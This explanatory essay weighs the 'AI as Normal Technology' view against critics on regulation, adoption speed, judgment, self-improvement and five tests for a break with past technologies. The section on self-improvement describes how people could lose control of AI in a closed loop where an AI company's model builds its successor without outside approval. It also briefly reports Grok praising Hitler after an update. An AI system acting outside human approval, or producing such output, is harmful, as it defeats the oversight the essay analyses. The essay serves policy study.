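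Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives three marks of an extraordinary measure. Such a measure targets harms that are anticipated but not yet observed, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. A measure need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

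"AI as Normal Technology" objects to restriction mainly because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and stopping their spread has still taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes force. AI doesn't require any material that is similarly hard to get. The paper estimates that models anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the leading ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to control which models people may publish, and tighten those controls each time models became cheaper to train.

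Proponents of this view also draw on the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would communicate in secret. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Governments could make society more resilient to cyberattacks by paying experts to find flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids. Programs that find flaws on a superhuman scale have been free for years, and defenders have benefited from them. Governments could also guard against biological attacks by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders and by tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures would help even if the attacker never used AI.

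Narayanan and Kapoor concede two important points. Attackers don't have to go through the slow process of adoption, so the delays that protect workers don't protect hospitals from hackers. Governments have also done little so far to build resilience, because it requires many agencies and organisations to act together, which is much harder than issuing an order to a few AI companies.

The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders do during it. Suppose a restriction keeps a hacking tool from criminals for four months. If hospitals need three months to repair the flaws the tool would find, the delay could prevent nearly all the harm, but if they need two years, they remain exposed for 20 months. Short restrictions and resilience therefore work better together, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access may help for a short time. The case for relying on resilience alone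 is weakest for harms that nobody could recover from.

### Has AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

The dispute over adoption begins with an American survey from August 2024, which found that 40% of adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most people used AI rarely. It accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, figures which imply that people were about 25% more productive while using it. A personal computer also cost far more to try than generative AI.

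The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and colleagues, cites surveys with higher figures. In these surveys, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI for coding, and, in one survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

These figures are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's. If 76% of doctors each consult a chatbot for five minutes in a 50-hour week, AI takes up 0.13% of all doctors' working time. Hours are the better measure of AI's effect on output but a poor measure of its influence, because a doctor can change a patient's treatment after a single question.

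*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests smartphones, search engines and social media as fairer comparisons than computers, since all three spread within years. If so, the speed of AI's adoption is less remarkable, because other recent digital technologies spread about as fast.

Evidence from 2026 is better on AI's effects than on the hours people spend using it. In May, Thompson noted that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whom many had expected AI to replace. The main sign of disruption is the fall in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. AI companies have adopted the technology very quickly, and by the autumn it was writing most of the code at both Google and Anthropic. So far, Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right about the wider economy, while their critics are right about the companies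 that build AI.

### Do users wait for institutions?

Alexander and colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool in the 2010s needed meetings, a contract and training sessions. A doctor can consult a chatbot without asking the hospital. In 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update. Its developer took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept consulting it.

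The average pace of adoption is a good guide to AI's effect on wages, but a poor guide to catastrophes that a single adopter could cause. If one hospital in a hundred uses AI recklessly, its own patients suffer and the other 99 can learn from the result. But if one laboratory in a hundred lets AI help it build a dangerous virus, everyone is at risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor are partly describing different institutions from the AI Futures Project. Their evidence comes largely from hospitals, courts and ordinary businesses, and they leave out armed forces. The AI Futures Project's scenario relies mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

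### Can AI replace judgment?

According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, every earlier technology gave people better tools for carrying out their decisions, whereas AI can make the decisions itself. The essay's example is chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted games in which a person and a computer played as a team. For years these teams beat computers playing alone, but by about 2013 the human partner no longer improved the team's play.

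Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI cannot yet do, which would become more valuable as automated work became cheap. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summarised the prospect for labour: "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." Chess is a hard case for their view, though it is also unusually favourable to machines, because the rules determine who has won and a lost game hurts nobody. Even in chess, teams of humans and machines were useful for about 16 years.

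*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, a prediction that will be easy to check. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the typical member of the public and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters. The institute extrapolated that the models would match the best forecasters by the middle of 2027.

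The evidence from 2026 does not yet show AI replacing human judgment across whole jobs, and Ford's decision to bring back experienced engineers is evidence against that. But AI can now work alone for much longer. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google had not released the code, and that the agents might have copied existing work. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The remaining human judgment went into writing the prompt, and people may need to supply less of it as models improve.

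### Speed limits and self-improvement

Alexander and colleagues deny that there is a fixed limit on how quickly AI can learn. A teenager can learn to drive passably in 10 or 20 hours, so the two decades of work on self-driving cars may only show that those systems learned inefficiently. AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less data.

This answers only part of the argument, because learning to drive safely is different from proving it. If human drivers cause one death in every 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its system does better, however quickly the system had learned. This limit will hold for very capable AI too, but only where a regulator or an insurer insists on such proof.

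The deepest disagreement is about AI that improves AI. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and make most objections irrelevant. In remarks quoted by O'Reilly, Narayanan did not think even such a loop would be an exception to the usual patterns. He and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, in laws, permissions and the habits of organisations, so a system cannot remove them by redesigning itself.

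In a later essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they could be wrong about this. They write that self-improvement might speed up research without limit, and might cause some sudden effects even if AI spread slowly through the economy. They therefore want early-warning systems for self-improvement.

This is a larger concession than it looks. The three stages of invention, application development and adoption normally involve different organisations, each of which can slow the process down. When an AI company uses its own model to build the next one, it carries out all three. No hospital board or customer has to agree, and the company's own rules replace most of the outside limits. If people do lose control of AI, it is therefore most likely to happen in a fully closed loop of this kind, in which no person has to approve the next step.

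### Five tests

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for whether AI is following the path of earlier technologies or breaking from it. The tests have no numerical thresholds, but each can take a measurable form:

| Test | What to measure | Sign of a break | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Share of January forecasts whose stated range contains the year's result | Most forecasts miss, in several fields | Mixed |
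| Self-improvement | Share of changes to AI systems that no person steers | Most changes, while research accelerates | No break, but closer |
| Governance | Serious incidents per million uses | A rise for several years despite new safeguards | Unknown |
| Resources | Yearly gain in ability from the same chips | Large gains without more chips, energy or human data | Limits loosening |
| Social absorption | Time from a widespread harm to a working remedy | Harms spread in months, remedies take years | Jobs stable, law slow |

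**Forecastability.** Cotra's January forecast of time horizons held up well, but the leap on ARC-AGI-3 came without warning. Forecastability also separates the two views less well than Makrehchi suggests, because a trend can be easy to forecast and still move too fast for any institution to keep up. Alexander and colleagues, for example, expect growth to be smooth but very fast, and they compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

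In October, only about 12% of Google DeepMind's code changes needed no human help, so its AI was far from improving itself without people. But Anthropic's faster progress suggests that AI can speed up research a good deal while people remain involved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of self-improvement by 2028 at 60%, according to Thompson.

**Governance.** The OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards rose by about 70% in 2025, and will rise by about another 50% in 2026 if reports continue at the rate of the first eight months. Each use of AI is becoming safer on average only if use is growing faster than the count, and nobody can tell whether it is without a reliable measure of use. The count also gives fatal and minor failures the same weight.

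Google DeepMind's experience suggests that chips still limit progress, but Anthropic's suggests that research can speed up for other reasons. Falling costs also mean a fixed supply of chips can do more each year.

**Social absorption.** Low unemployment suggests that the labour market is coping with AI. Law is adapting more slowly, as the main duties for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act will start to apply at least three years after its adoption. If AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) grew tenfold a year, it would grow a thousandfold in that time.

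Two of the tests together would separate the rival views better than any single test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that even if research sped up enormously, daily life and the economy would change over decades. The AI Futures Project expects those changes to follow quickly from faster research. Faster research at Anthropic alongside ordinary economic growth fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but the acceleration is only about a year old. Several more years of this pattern would be strong evidence for their view, while a sudden change in employment or output soon after research sped up again would be strong evidence against it.
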